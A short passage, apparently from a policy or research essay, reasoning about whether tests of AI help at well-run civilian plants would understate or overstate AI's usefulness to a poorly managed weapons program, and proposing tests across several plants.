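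Tests at civilian plants would probably understate how much AI could help a badly managed weapons program, which has more waste to eliminate. They could also overstate it, because a commercial plant has reliable records, legal suppliers and staff who can report problems without fear. Testing several plants, some better managed than others, would give some idea of which effect is larger.
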